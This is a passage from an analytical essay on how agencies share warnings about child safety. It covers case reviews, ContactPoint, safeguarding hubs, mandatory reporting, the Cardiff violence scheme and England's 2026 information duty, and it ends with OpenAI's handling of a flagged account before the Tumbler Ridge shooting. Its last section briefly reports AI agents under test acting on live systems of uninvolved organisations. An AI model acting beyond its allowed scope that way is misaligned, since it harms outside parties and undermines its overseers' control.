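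Omar Manzar, a doctor who assessed Calocane several times, told the inquiry it was "astonishing" that the University of Nottingham, where Calocane studied, did not know he had attacked police officers or that he had been in detention in September 2021. Nobody had shown Manzar texts from 2020 in which Calocane wrote to his brother about breaking people's heads with his hands, so here again a relative had seen something that a professional assessing the danger had not.

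Sky News' *Valdo Calocane* (2026) also reports that one document described Calocane as "usually a very polite and gentle personable young man", and that a witness admitted she could not identify where the wording had come from. A reader cannot tell whether it was a nurse's recent observation, a relative's opinion or a line copied from an old form. The shared assessment that Fulford wants could spread such a description to every agency at once, and each might be reassured by it.

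## What hundreds of case reviews show together, and how far they can be trusted

An inquiry into one death can't show whether the failures it uncovered are common. To find out, the government has paid researchers since 2001 to read England's case reviews in batches and look for patterns. Their nine national analyses cover cases from 1998 to 2019, and poor information sharing is a recurring problem in them. But every case ended in death or serious harm, which limits what anyone can infer from how often a failure appears.

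### How researchers make the national analyses

*Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) looks back over all nine analyses. The first two each used a sample of only 40 reviews, because officials kept no central record. For the next seven, teams led or jointly led by the University of East Anglia identified nearly every review, and these analyses include data on more than 1,700 cases.

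For the last of the nine, *Learning for the future* (2022), Dickens, Taylor and colleagues started with 235 cases that led to a review between April 2017 and September 2019. Official notifications gave them basic facts about each case, such as the child's age and the type of harm. They had the final reports for 166 cases and counted how many noted domestic violence, parental mental illness and other features. They studied 49 reports in depth and used smaller groups of reports for particular topics. Their chapter on how professionals communicate draws on 23 reports, so there is much less evidence about information sharing than the total of 235 cases suggests.

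The counts also depend on what each reviewer thought worth recording. Reviewers noted poverty in 35 per cent of cases from 2014 to 2017 and in 49 per cent from 2017 to 2019. Dickens and colleagues can't tell whether families had become poorer or reviewers were paying more attention to poverty.

### What the analyses found

Peter Sidebotham and colleagues analysed the reviews of 2011 to 2014 and found that 65 of the 66 reports they examined in detail (98 per cent) mentioned information sharing. The count doesn't show how often sharing failed, because government guidance since 1999 has told reviewers to look for lessons about how agencies work together, and a reviewer who follows it will probably mention information sharing whether it went well or badly.

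The descriptions of what went wrong are more useful than the count. Several analyses describe staff who took false reassurance from electronic records because they assumed that a colleague who could open an entry had read and understood it. The analysis for 2009 to 2011 found signs that some staff strictly followed the forms and criteria and stopped thinking critically about the case. Professionals also hesitated to question one another and seldom settled their disagreements about risk.

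In many of the 2017 to 2019 cases, one agency had information that pointed to danger but the others didn't accept or understand it. Dickens and colleagues conclude that exchanging information is "necessary but not sufficient" for communication, and that professionals have to explain what they know in terms that people trained in other fields can understand. Reder and Duncan had reached much the same view from theory nearly twenty years earlier.

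Children's social care was already working with 57 per cent of the children in those cases and had previously known another 19 per cent, so the council had already heard of most of them. Social care had never known the remaining 23 per cent. A first referral might have changed the outcome mainly for this group, if anyone had seen a reason to make one.

Case reviews in their present form began in 2018, when the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel took over national oversight, and their findings have changed little since. The Safeguarding and Domestic Abuse Sector Podcast's *The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel Annual Report 2024–25* (2026) describes the themes of the Panel's latest annual report as familiar: the vulnerability of babies, and the way neglect, domestic abuse, mental illness, drugs and poverty combine. In autumn 2026 the Panel published ten "persistent themes", including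 information sharing and triangulation. Safeguarding Network's *Persistent safeguarding themes from the CSPR panel* explains that this means professionals should bring together facts from different sources and consider what they show as a whole.

The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Q4 rapid review analysis* gives more recent figures, from 60 rapid reviews of incidents between January and March 2026. Half of the incidents were deaths, and 48 per cent of the children were under one. Reviewers identified "hidden males" as a theme in 30 per cent of the reviews, usually fathers or partners whom professionals knew too little about.

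### Which cases get a review

Under the old system, an area had to hold a serious case review if a child had died and somebody knew or suspected that abuse or neglect had played a part. If the child had survived with serious harm, the area had to hold a review only if there was also cause for concern about how the agencies had worked together. From 2015, areas had to review the cases of children who survived unless they had definitive evidence that there were no such concerns.

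This makes the non-fatal cases, which were 44 per cent of all cases from 2017 to 2019, very weak evidence of how common poor joint working is. How often it appears in these cases partly reflects the rule used to select them.

Local judgement also affects the number of reviews. Until 2017, reviews covered about 28 deaths a year that maltreatment had directly caused, and that number hardly changed. These deaths made up less than a quarter of the cases reviewed between 2014 and 2017. In most of the others, somebody had to decide whether harm was serious enough to justify a review, or whether neglect had contributed enough to a death. Larger councils held fewer reviews per head of population, possibly because they were busier. The number of reviews fell sharply after 2010, when the government began requiring areas to publish them, and in 2014 a national panel of independent experts complained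 of "a deep reluctance in some instances" to hold them.

The current figures have the same uncertainty. Councils reported 338 serious incidents in 2024–25, down from 456 two years earlier, according to Community Care's *Number of reported child deaths or serious harm cases down*. The fall may reflect less harm to children or less reporting. In its *Annual Report 2023 to 2024*, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel said it believed that councils were probably under-reporting. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar selection problem.

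Serious incidents are also very rare. The Department for Education's *Serious incident notifications* puts the 2026 rate at about one notification for every 34,000 children in England. Nearly all referrals to councils are about children who will never feature in a case review.

### The missing comparison group

Few cases end this badly, so it matters how often information sharing also goes wrong in the rest. Suppose social workers know of 100,000 children, 100 of whom will die or suffer serious harm. Suppose too, generously, that the 98 per cent figure means what people often take it to mean, and that agencies failed to share something important in 98 of those 100 cases. How much we can infer about a child's risk from such a failure then depends on how many of the other 99,900 cases also contain one.

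| Share of cases ending well that contain a gap | Risk for a child whose case has a gap | Risk for a child whose case has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 103 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 613 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 98% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The average risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If only 10 per cent of the cases that end well contain a gap, a case with a gap is about ten times as likely as the average case to end in disaster, and a manager should want to know about it at once. If 60 per cent do, a gap is only weak evidence of danger, and the manager would have to look into about 60,000 cases to reach the 98 children.

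But gaps could still be dangerous if the figure were 60 per cent. In the table, a child whose case has a gap is still at more than thirty times the risk of one whose case has none. Gaps would be a poor way to predict which cases will end in death, but closing them might still save many lives. The thirtyfold difference is uncertain, though, because it depends on how many fatal cases had no gap, and the only evidence for that is one report out of 66. There would be no link only if gaps were just as common in cases that end well. That could be true, because if an unreturned phone call counts as a gap, a determined reader could probably find one in almost any long file.

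The nine national analyses can't supply the second figure because they contain no cases that ended well. Dickens and colleagues report that other research and inspections find similar problems with information exchange, so the reviewed cases are "not entirely out of the ordinary". The Sheffield dental staff described earlier told other professionals about only a minority of the children who missed appointments. These findings suggest that gaps are common in everyday work, but they don't provide a number for the table, because most missed dental appointments aren't warnings of abuse.

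Researchers could test whether gaps in information sharing are more common in cases that end in disaster. They would match each reviewed case with several others that had looked equally worrying at referral, remove the outcomes from all the files, and ask experienced readers to mark the gaps. Even a large difference wouldn't settle whether gaps cause deaths, since an overstretched council may both share information badly and visit families too late.

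Without cases that ended well, it is also hard to judge what harm a reform might do. Sidebotham and colleagues concluded from the reviews of 2011 to 2014 that British culture puts too much weight on privacy, and called for children's safety to come first. They may be right, but case reviews show only the harm that followed when staff did not share what they knew. The reviews leave out families harmed by a mistaken report and parents who stopped confiding in a health visitor.

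### Why the readers must not know the ending

Removing the endings would matter because people can't easily set aside what they know. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about how the war had ended, and told each of the others that one of the four outcomes had happened, whether or not it was true. He then asked all the students how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

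Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Students given a false ending also thought that ending more likely. The ending Fischhoff gave them also affected which facts in the account they judged relevant. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

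Like the students who knew the ending, a reviewer knows how the case turned out. The most damaging effect of this knowledge may be on which facts seem relevant. A family's records can run to hundreds of entries, and a reviewer who knows that the stepfather killed the child will notice each mention of him and pass over the worrying entries about everyone else. The same bias might lead a reader who knows that a child came to no harm to excuse an equally serious gap.

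Dickens and colleagues think that some messages from case reviews have been counter-productive because they created "an illusion of simplicity and predictability". They list reasons someone might not pass on a concern: she is busy and knows the recipient is too, the last person she rang put her off, she isn't sure whom to tell, or she knows there is no service to help the family. These reasons look like excuses in hindsight, but they can seem quite sensible on an ordinary day when the child will probably be fine.

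### Munro's criticism

In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work* (1999), Eileen Munro of the London School of Economics analysed all 45 inquiry reports on child abuse published in Britain between 1973 and 1994 to find out what mistakes professionals make. Professionals had relied on whatever information was closest to hand and overlooked what other agencies knew. They gave too much weight to vivid facts and to those they heard first or last. Above all, they were slow to change their minds about a family as contrary evidence built up, and they were more critical of new information when it contradicted their view.

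Psychologists have found similar errors in hidden-profile experiments, which don't start from a death, and this makes the errors more believable. But Munro's material came from inquiries, where hindsight is especially likely to make people look slow to change their minds, because evidence "builds up" much more clearly for a reader who knows the outcome.

In 2010 the government asked Munro to review the whole child protection system, and her final report appeared in 2011. By then she mainly criticised the way officials responded to tragedies. An inquiry would trace a death to human error and stop there, which naturally led officials to press staff to be more careful, write another procedure and check that everyone followed it. Munro accepted that each reform had often been well designed, but together the reforms made staff spend so much effort on complying with rules that they had less left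 for the varied needs of children. She also thought that case reviews had failed to foster a culture of learning from mistakes.

She wanted reviewers to ask why an action had made sense to the person at the time, given the workload, the computer system and the habits of the office. This systems approach partly corrects for hindsight because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the person could see. Accident investigators in other industries use similar methods.

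The government accepted much of this, but procedures proved hard to remove. It cut its main guidance on protecting children from 390 pages in 2010 to 97 in 2013. The social work scholar Nigel Parton followed the new document's links and found 45 further pieces of guidance, about 3,500 pages in total. The 2018 edition linked to nearly 90 pieces of guidance.

The systems approach hasn't transformed the reviews either. *Annual review of local child safeguarding practice reviews* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) covers the 84 reviews that areas completed in 2021. The reviewers named a range of methodologies, but most of them did much the same things. The quality of a review depended mainly on its individual author and had no apparent connection with the choice of methodology.

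Officials have said for years that reviews are for learning, but a government-commissioned review by Alan Wood in 2016 found that people still saw them as a way to decide who was at fault. At events that Dickens and colleagues held in 2022, some practitioners welcomed the chance to take part, while others worried that reviews could "grind practitioners into the ground". Practitioners who fear this will probably be careful about what they tell a reviewer. Yet the public has a fair claim to know who made a bad decision, and a review that attributes everything to the system doesn't tell them.

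### What a review can still show

Case reviews are still useful, because one well-documented case can prove that something can happen, even though working out how often it happens requires a comparison group. If a review finds that a council filed a teacher's referral as a "contact" without telling her, the council can fix that fault without knowing how many other children it affected. A single case can also disprove a general claim, such as the belief that warnings fail only because nobody sends them.

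A review can't easily show which fault mattered. A long file may contain thirty faults, and the reviewer has to judge for each one whether the child would have lived if somebody had corrected it. Listing all thirty avoids that judgement but doesn't tell the reader which to fix first.

The defence also assumes that reviewers find out how the failure happened, and often they don't. In the 2021 reviews, Dickens and colleagues could rarely see the detail of front-line work, such as what a social worker said on the doorstep or how a conversation between two professionals went. The national panel of experts complained in 2014 about reviewers who ignored fear, exhaustion and overwork. Dickens and colleagues point out the irony that reviewers have regularly criticised social workers for lacking curiosity and failing to ask why, while critics have made the same complaints about the reviews.

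### Lessons that arrive late

When the government introduced these reviews in 1988, it expected areas to finish them within two or three weeks. The limit is now six months. Dickens and colleagues found that the reviews completed in 2021 had taken a median of 58 weeks after the rapid review, against a required 26. Only five of the 75 with usable dates met the deadline, and the slowest took more than two and a half years. These figures may understate the delays because they leave out unfinished reviews. Areas had started 372 reviews since 2018 and completed 117 by the end of 2021, although some of the rest were still within the six-month limit.

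Reviewers often wait for a criminal trial or an inquest. Earlier research also found delays while officials argued over whether a case qualified for review, replaced the lead reviewer or prepared the family for publication. By the time the findings appear, the staff involved may have left and the council may have reorganised the team that made the mistake.

Rapid reviews are much quicker, with a median of three weeks from incident to review in the 2021 sample. But areas don't publish them, so another council with the same weakness may never learn what the review found. London's safeguarding partnerships have partly solved this by pooling anonymised copies. The London Safeguarding Children Partnership's *London Rapid Reviews Analysis Report* (2025) is the first analysis to cover the whole city, and the partnership plans to repeat it every year. Dickens and colleagues would have areas publish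 a short summary of lessons and an action plan from each rapid review. They would also hold fewer full reviews and keep them for cases that could teach something new.

### Whether anyone acts on the recommendations

For years, reviewers made more recommendations than any organisation could follow. Reviews from 2009 to 2011 averaged 47 recommendations. The average then fell to seven, and was ten in a sample from 2017 to 2019. Wood, who called the serious case review a "discredited model", found that many recommendations were predictable or banal and addressed to nobody in particular. One of his examples, "better information sharing", doesn't specify whether staff failed to notice, record, send or understand the warning, so a council could treat a training day as a sufficient response.

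Dickens and colleagues asked 22 local partnerships what had happened after their reviews. The partnerships thought a recommendation was more likely to make a difference if they could easily turn it into a specific plan, and less likely if it concerned something beyond their control, such as national funding. They passed lessons on through short videos and "seven-minute briefings", and used audits to look for changes in practice. But they struggled to show that their agencies' culture had changed or that staff now worked differently with families. The partnerships were also reporting on themselves, and they had an interest in showing progress.

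Some reviews have led to visible changes. After one, an area offered free training to pub and hotel staff and taxi drivers to help them recognise and report child sexual exploitation. The idea is sensible, though Dickens and colleagues accept that its effect is hard to quantify. A workshop participant in the research for an earlier national analysis complained that there was little evidence that reviews produced lasting change, "and yet a huge industry has been created around it".

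The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel has since commissioned research into how areas could learn more from their reviews. Its *Learning Support and Capability Project*, published in May 2025, maps the review process and the decisions within it, and describes a "high degree of variability across all stages". This variation is a problem for improving reviews. It is also a problem for counting them, because a percentage drawn from many areas may combine reviews that had little in common.

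Dickens and colleagues doubt that more reviews would teach much about the familiar failings. They would rather get the existing lessons to busy staff in time and in a form they can absorb. They also say the lessons areas have found hardest to apply, such as reasonable workloads and enough experienced staff, need national decisions and money, which a local review can't provide.

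## What happened when governments tried to improve sharing

Governments have created national databases, shared offices and new legal duties in response to calls for better information sharing. Few of these reforms were evaluated in a way that could show whether they made anyone safer. Feinstein and colleagues found no evidence that better sharing reduces child deaths, and none on which way of improving sharing works best. The most encouraging results come from a scheme in Cardiff that does not share names.

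### ContactPoint

After Victoria Climbié's death, Lord Laming asked the government to study a national database of children, and ministers built one called ContactPoint. The Independent reported that it held the names, ages and addresses of all 11 million under-18s in England, with contact details for their parents, schools and family doctors. It held no case notes, but it showed which other professionals were working with a child, so a teacher worried about a pupil could look up the social worker's number and ring.

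Before the launch of ContactPoint, the Department for Children, Schools and Families surveyed practitioners to measure the problem. The average practitioner spent two hours a month looking for the other professionals involved with a child, and found the right details 79 per cent of the time, according to CYP Now's *Impact of ContactPoint will be tracked by annual survey*. The department then tried the database in 18 council areas and with two national charities. It had trained 800 practitioners by the end of the trial, and DCSF (2009) forecast that the full system would save practitioners at least five million hours a year. Nursery World's *Contactpoint Rolls Out* reports that more than three-quarters of practitioners expected the database to help them.

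The forecast was ambitious because saving five million hours a year, at two hours a month per person, meant ending all of this searching for about 208,000 people. Digital Health's *Professionals start using ContactPoint* puts the cost at £224 million to set up and £41 million a year to run. If the forecast was right, running costs would have been about £8 per hour saved, which is cheap. The department planned to repeat the survey every year to check, but a new government closed the database in August 2010, about a year after its launch.

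The objections were mainly about privacy. Hundreds of thousands of teachers, police officers and social workers had access, and a violent father might learn from one of them where his family had moved. Councils had hidden the details of more than 51,500 children who could be at risk if their addresses were visible. Brown, a privacy researcher at Oxford, co-wrote a report on government databases that described ContactPoint as "almost certainly illegal" under human rights or data protection law. The new government called it "disproportionate and unjustifiable", according to Management in Practice's *£224m child protection database to be closed down* (2010), which also mentions delays and technical problems.

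Ministers closed ContactPoint without learning whether it protected children. It would probably have helped someone who didn't know whom to call, but it would have done much less for Victoria Climbié, because the services dealing with her were already in contact with each other.

### The Integrated Children's System

The Integrated Children's System was an electronic case record meant to improve what social workers wrote down. It had standard forms for each stage of an assessment and deadlines for completing them. If every council recorded the same facts in the same order, a manager or new social worker should be able to pick up a case quickly.

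Researchers at the University of York studied four pilot sites for the Integrated Children's System in England and Wales between 2004 and 2006. The government commissioned the evaluation but never published it, according to Digital Health's *Integrated children’s system failed to prove itself* (2008). Staff in 14 focus groups and a survey liked the idea, and most thought the system would lead to real progress in time, Community Care reports. They welcomed more readable records and better security. But the evaluators found serious problems in practice. Shaw, Bell and Sinclair later argued that these were "inherent rather than transitory", so more training and faster computers would not fix them. In their summary for social workers, Bell, Shaw and colleagues called the system promising and well-intentioned but said it had not been shown to be fit for purpose.

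Workload was the main complaint. Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues studied five councils over two years and found that long forms and rigid deadlines led staff to take shortcuts, such as closing a referral early to meet a target. Social workers told the team that they spent 60 to 80 per cent of their time at a computer. In November 2008 the Guardian ran the headline "Child protection stifled by £30m computer system", quoted in *The Chiasmus of Design*. The following year ministers let councils adapt the system or drop parts of it.

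The forms may have helped with recording, the second of the six steps, but they took time from noticing and acting, which require somebody to visit the family. Staff could easily have spent the hours saved by a database like ContactPoint on filling in the forms.

### Safeguarding hubs

From about 2010 many councils set up multi-agency safeguarding hubs, where staff from the council, the police and the health service sit in one office and screen new referrals. When a school reports a bruise on a child, they each search their own agency's records and pool what they find before deciding what to do. The hub should therefore identify children about whom each agency has only one weak sign of harm.

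The Home Office interviewed people in 37 council areas for a 2014 report and found that 26 of the areas had some form of joint screening. Staff said it gave them a more accurate view of risk and a better understanding of one another's work. Crockett and colleagues at the University of Greenwich studied five London boroughs in 2013 and found that decisions came faster after hubs opened, taking about half as long in some categories.

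Speed and staff opinion are easy to measure, but neither shows that the decisions were right. The number of investigations is as ambiguous here as it was in the trial of social workers in schools. Deaths and serious injuries would be the obvious test, but they are too rare for one council to detect a change. A council with 68,000 children would expect about two serious incident notifications a year, and a hub that prevented a quarter of them would reduce the average to one and a half. An evaluator would need roughly a century of records from before the hub opened, and another century from afterwards, to have a good chance of detecting that improvement. Combining data from many councils would be quicker, but so many opened hubs at around the same time that few were left for comparison.

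The government's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act Policy Summary Notes* (2026) cite evaluations of hubs as evidence that working together can improve outcomes for children, but give no figures. The notes use this evidence to support a more ambitious version, the multi-agency child protection team, which every area should have from 2027. An early evaluation of the trial areas, published in July 2025, found signs of closer collaboration, but it studied how the scheme was running, so it can't establish that children are safer. The wider programme that includes the teams will cost £2.4 billion over three years.

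A hub can also create a new gap if other agencies treat a referral to it as the end of their job, as Lancashire police did in the Southport case.

### Laws that require people to report

Hubs can only screen what people send them. Many countries have tried to increase the number of reports through mandatory reporting laws, which require certain professionals to tell the authorities if they suspect child abuse. Supporters expect these laws to reach children whom a hesitant teacher would not otherwise have reported, while opponents expect many false alarms.

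Western Australia provides an unusually clear test of mandatory reporting because it introduced its law for child sexual abuse on 1 January 2009, later than most other Australian states. The law covers doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers. Mathews, Lee and Norman (2016) compared these professions' reports from the three years before the law with those from the four years after it.

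| Average per year | 2006–08 | 2009–12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 3.7 times as many |
| Investigations | 451 | 1,363 | 3 times as many |
| Confirmed cases | 160 | 327 | Twice as many |

Both sides were right. Investigators confirmed 167 more cases of sexual abuse a year, which is a large gain, so the extra reports were not all trivial. But reports rose much faster than confirmed cases. There were about four reports for each confirmed case before the law, and about 11 additional reports for each additional confirmed case after it. Investigators also carried out about 745 more investigations a year that did not confirm abuse. Some of those children may well have been abused, since investigators often can't prove abuse, but many families will have been investigated for nothing.

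Money and staff affected the result. The share of reports that the authorities investigated fell in the first two years, which suggests they had not expected so many reports, but it later recovered. In a department that could not expand, the additional reports might have delayed help for children staff already knew were in danger. The study also had no comparison state, so publicity about abuse may have caused part of the increase.

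New South Wales had a much broader duty, and by 2007–08 it received about 300,000 reports a year. An official inquiry led by James Wood, a former judge, found that too many of them did not need a child protection response. In January 2010 the state raised its threshold from a risk of harm to a risk of significant harm. Requiring more people to report doesn't obviously help either. Some American states require every adult to report, and Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017) found no significant difference between those states and the rest in the rate of confirmed physical abuse.

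These studies measure reports and confirmed cases, and confirming a case is only the first step in protecting a child. None of them shows that the laws reduced deaths. Feinstein and colleagues note that directors of children's services in England have worried about a large rise in unsubstantiated referrals, and the Australian figures suggest they should expect one.

### A duty that the US Air Force ignored

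Professionals in Western Australia responded strongly to a new duty, but agencies can also fail to meet a duty for decades. On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley shot and killed 25 people, one of them pregnant, at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Five years earlier, while he was in the US Air Force, a court-martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and his young stepson. Under American law, that conviction barred him from buying a gun, and the Defense Department's rules required the Air Force to send his fingerprints and the outcome of his case to the FBI. The Air Force sent neither, so dealers who checked the FBI's records found nothing against him and sold him guns.

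The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that the Air Force had missed four opportunities to send the fingerprints and two to send the outcome, without a valid reason for any of them. The message was a standard form about a proven crime, so nobody had to interpret a vague concern or weigh a family's privacy against a child's safety, and the FBI would have known what to do with it.

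Missing forms were common. The Inspector General had begun checking for them before the shooting, and in December 2017 he published results for 2,502 convictions from 2015 and 2016. The services had failed to send fingerprints in 601 cases (24 per cent) and the final outcome in 780 (31 per cent).

| Service | Fingerprints missing | Outcome missing |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 28% | 41% |
| Navy | 29% | 36% |
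| Marine Corps | 29% | 36% |
| Air Force | 14% | 14% |

The Air Force had the best record of the four, but still failed to send about one form in seven. The Inspector General had reported the same problem in 1997, when the Army and Navy failed to send fingerprints in more than 80 per cent of the cases he examined and the Air Force in 38 per cent. Failure rates had fallen considerably over twenty years, but nobody had made sure the remaining forms were sent.

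A complete record might not have prevented the shooting, because Kelley could have tried to buy a gun from a private seller, who would not have had to run a background check. A federal judge still held the government 60 per cent responsible in 2021. Congress had already passed the Fix NICS Act of 2018, named after the background check system, which added monitoring and penalties to an existing duty to report. Federal agencies must now certify twice a year whether they are sending their records. The Justice Department publishes the names of agencies that fall short, and their political appointees can lose bonuses.

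### Cardiff: sharing places and times

Jonathan Shepherd, a surgeon who repaired the faces of people injured in fights, noticed that Cardiff's police did not know about many of the assaults on his patients. Some victims did not report them because they were afraid of their attackers, and others because they did not want to explain their own part in the fight. He helped set up a scheme in which hospitals told the police and the council where and when violence happened, without identifying the victims.

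Reception staff in emergency departments asked each assault patient for the exact location, the time and the weapon. The hospital removed the names and passed on the rest, and analysts combined it with police records to map where violence was concentrated. A group from the health service, the police and the council then used the maps to decide what to change. For example, they could send patrols to a street at closing time, or press a bar with many glass injuries to switch to plastic glasses.

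Florence, Shepherd and colleagues evaluated the scheme in the BMJ in 2011. They compared Cardiff with 14 cities in England and Wales that the Home Office classed as most similar to it, before and during 51 months of sharing. The table gives monthly rates per 100,000 people. The last column compares Cardiff's rate with what it would have been without the scheme, adjusted for other differences between the cities.

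| Measure | Cardiff | Comparison cities | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 7 to 5 | 5 to 8 | 42% lower |
| Woundings recorded by police | 54 to 82 | 54 to 114 | 32% lower |
| Less serious assaults recorded by police | 15 to 20 | 42 to 33 | 38% higher |

Hospital admissions are the most reliable of the three measures, because changes in how police record crime don't affect them. Florence and colleagues suggest that less serious assaults rose because police were reaching fights earlier, before anyone was badly hurt. In a later economic study, they estimated that the scheme saved society £82 for every pound spent on it. It cost about £108,000 to set up and £210,000 a year to run, a tiny fraction of what ContactPoint cost.

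Cardiff was not chosen at random, and its admission rate started above the average for the other cities, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. More than half of the change in the gap between Cardiff and the other cities came from rising violence in those cities. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that Cardiff would otherwise have followed the same path as they did. Shepherd was also evaluating his own idea.

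The results were less impressive when Boyle and colleagues (2013) introduced the same kind of sharing in Cambridge, without the university support that Cardiff had. The number of assault patients rose at first, then returned to its earlier level after the hospital improved its data, and admissions did not change. Violent crime recorded by the police fell, but the researchers could not tell whether the scheme was the cause. In Atlanta, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that 83 per cent of the violent injuries they studied in hospital records did not appear in police records. Hospitals there clearly have information that the police lack, but the finding doesn't show that sharing it reduces violence.

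Despite these doubts, the Cardiff scheme avoids several problems that arise when agencies share names. Receptionists don't have to judge whether a patient's story is serious enough to pass on, because every assault is counted. Patients have little reason to avoid the hospital or lie, since the police will not learn who they are. A false alarm also does less harm. If the map is wrong, police patrol a quiet street, whereas a mistaken referral can send a social worker to an innocent family's home.

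The high number of assaults in a city centre also helps, because a pattern appears within months and the police and council can act on it without knowing who will fight next. Anonymous sharing therefore suits dangers that recur in the same place or from the same cause. It cannot identify a particular child who is in danger at home, or a particular teenager who may attack someone.

### The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026

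England has now returned to sharing names, through a general duty in section 4 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*. The duty applies to councils, NHS bodies, the police, prisons, probation and youth justice services, and to schools and childcare providers designated by regulations. It also covers organisations that provide services for any of these bodies, including family doctors and dentists (Powell, 2026, *From today 30 September new Information Duty Statutory Guidance comes into force*).

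The duty applies when one of these organisations holds information that it considers relevant to a child's safety or welfare, even if the information is about someone else. It must give the information to another organisation on the list if it considers that doing so may help the recipient protect the child or promote the child's welfare. It must share only what serves that purpose. The same test applies when another organisation asks for the information.

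Suppose a family doctor learns that a father has started drinking heavily. If she thinks this matters for his baby and that knowing may help the health visitor, she must pass it on. She is exempt if she thinks telling the health visitor would harm the child more than keeping quiet, perhaps because the father would guess who had told and stop bringing the baby to the clinic. A general worry that patients will confide less in doctors is not enough, because the exception covers only harm to this child.

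Sharing under the duty does not breach any obligation of confidence, so the father could not complain that the doctor had broken her promise of secrecy. Data protection law still governs how she shares the information. The law already allowed most of this, but according to the policy notes, ministers wanted a duty as well because practitioners had told officials they often felt confident sharing only when there were serious child protection concerns. The new test is much easier to meet than the one for a section 47 enquiry, which should help with the weak signs that no agency would have passed on alone.

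But the duty depends on what the holder of the information "considers" relevant. A nurse who believes a false story about a swing has no duty to mention the bruise, because she sees nothing relevant in it. Section 4 does not oblige the recipient to reply or act. It also sets no penalty for ignoring the duty and, unlike the law Congress passed after Sutherland Springs, makes nobody responsible for counting how often that happens. The government says in a press release, *Families to save up to £1,000 as children’s reforms become law* (2026), that the duty will help to prevent cases like Sara Sharif's, but her school reported her bruises before the duty existed.

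The information sharing duty has applied since September 2026. Statutory guidance followed a summer consultation and comes with template agreements that local agencies can adapt. Local Government Lawyer's *Directors of Children's Services urge greater clarity in information sharing duty* (2026) reports that directors responding to the consultation found the greater clarity about confidentiality "broadly helpful" but wanted other points made clearer. It is too early to know whether referrals have risen as they did in Western Australia.

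### One number for each child

Section 4 also allows ministers to choose a single identifying number for children, but the number is not yet in use. Once regulations are in place, designated organisations will have to include it when they process information about a child, if they think this is likely to help someone protect the child or promote their welfare. They may leave it out if including it would do the child more harm than good, or if they don't know the number and finding it would cause unreasonable delay. The number does not require a central register like ContactPoint, which thousands of staff could search.

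Ministers intend to introduce a number that different agencies can use to identify each child by 2029, and it will probably be the NHS number (Lucas, 2026, *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems*). Schools already give each pupil a number, but other agencies don't recognise it, as a minister explained in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pupils* (2025). The Department for Education began testing the NHS number with Wigan council in April 2025. The first phase aimed only to find out whether the council could link more children's records correctly (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Children*). The main lesson in the policy notes is that a number will probably not be enough without common rules for recording details such as names and dates of birth. The notes give no success rate for matching and don't report whether matched records changed a decision about a child.

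In a separate pilot, seven Welsh councils tried to find children missing from education by combining health service and school lists, using names, addresses and dates of birth. Staff in one area had to match a quarter of the health records by hand, and another council estimated that matching everything would take nearly 500 hours, according to Schools Week. Some councils thought the results did not justify the effort. A shared number should remove much of that work if each organisation has attached the right number to each child.

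The department is now preparing to test NHS numbers in the software that schools use to manage pupil records. Lucas reports that privacy experts are worried about the numbers being lost or exposed. Unlike ContactPoint, the scheme may have no single database to break into, but a number that links a child's school, medical and social care records would make each stolen record more revealing.

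## How news of AI incidents reached other organisations, 2025 to 2026

News of a danger can reach people late because the organisation responsible takes weeks to discover what has happened, or because it knows and doesn't tell anyone. The people at risk can't know which is the case, because they hear nothing either way. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second kind of delay, since nobody can report an event they haven't noticed. To detect incidents sooner, a company has to watch its own systems more closely.

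Both kinds of delay appear in four cases from 2025 and 2026. In one, OpenAI banned a user who went on to commit a mass shooting in Canada. In the other three, AI agents being tested acted on the live websites or computers of organisations that were not involved in the test.

### Tumbler Ridge: a warning judged too weak to send

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed whether the user had broken the company's rules and debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but judged that the case fell below its threshold for referring a case to them. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

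O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. She wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence from what they could see in June. OpenAI had therefore detected a possible danger about eight months before the attack, and the important delay was in telling others about it. Staff noticed and recorded the warning, the first two of the six steps, but it stopped at the third, when someone has to judge it worth passing on.

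The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who cover the town, had other information about the user. After the shooting they said that officers had visited the family's home several times over the user's mental health, and had once seized guns there but later returned them to their owner. An officer who remembered seizing the guns might have found the user's conversations more alarming than OpenAI's reviewers did.

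OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, "credible and imminent planning", made it hard to combine what the company knew with what the police knew. The test is sensible for deciding whether to send officers to somebody's home, but OpenAI applied it to the earlier decision about whether to tell the police. Teachers in England can ask a social worker for advice about a child without starting an investigation. OpenAI may have felt it had no such option, since a message to the police about a named person can easily lead to a visit. A high threshold is more reasonable if the only organisation available to receive a report has such intrusive powers.

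Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already dealt with the user and might have filed the referral without acting on it. In the Southport case, police did not arrest the future attacker even when he was found with a knife on a bus.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has made its criteria for referring accounts more flexible, because a user may be close to violence without discussing the target, means or timing in a chat. Specialists in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

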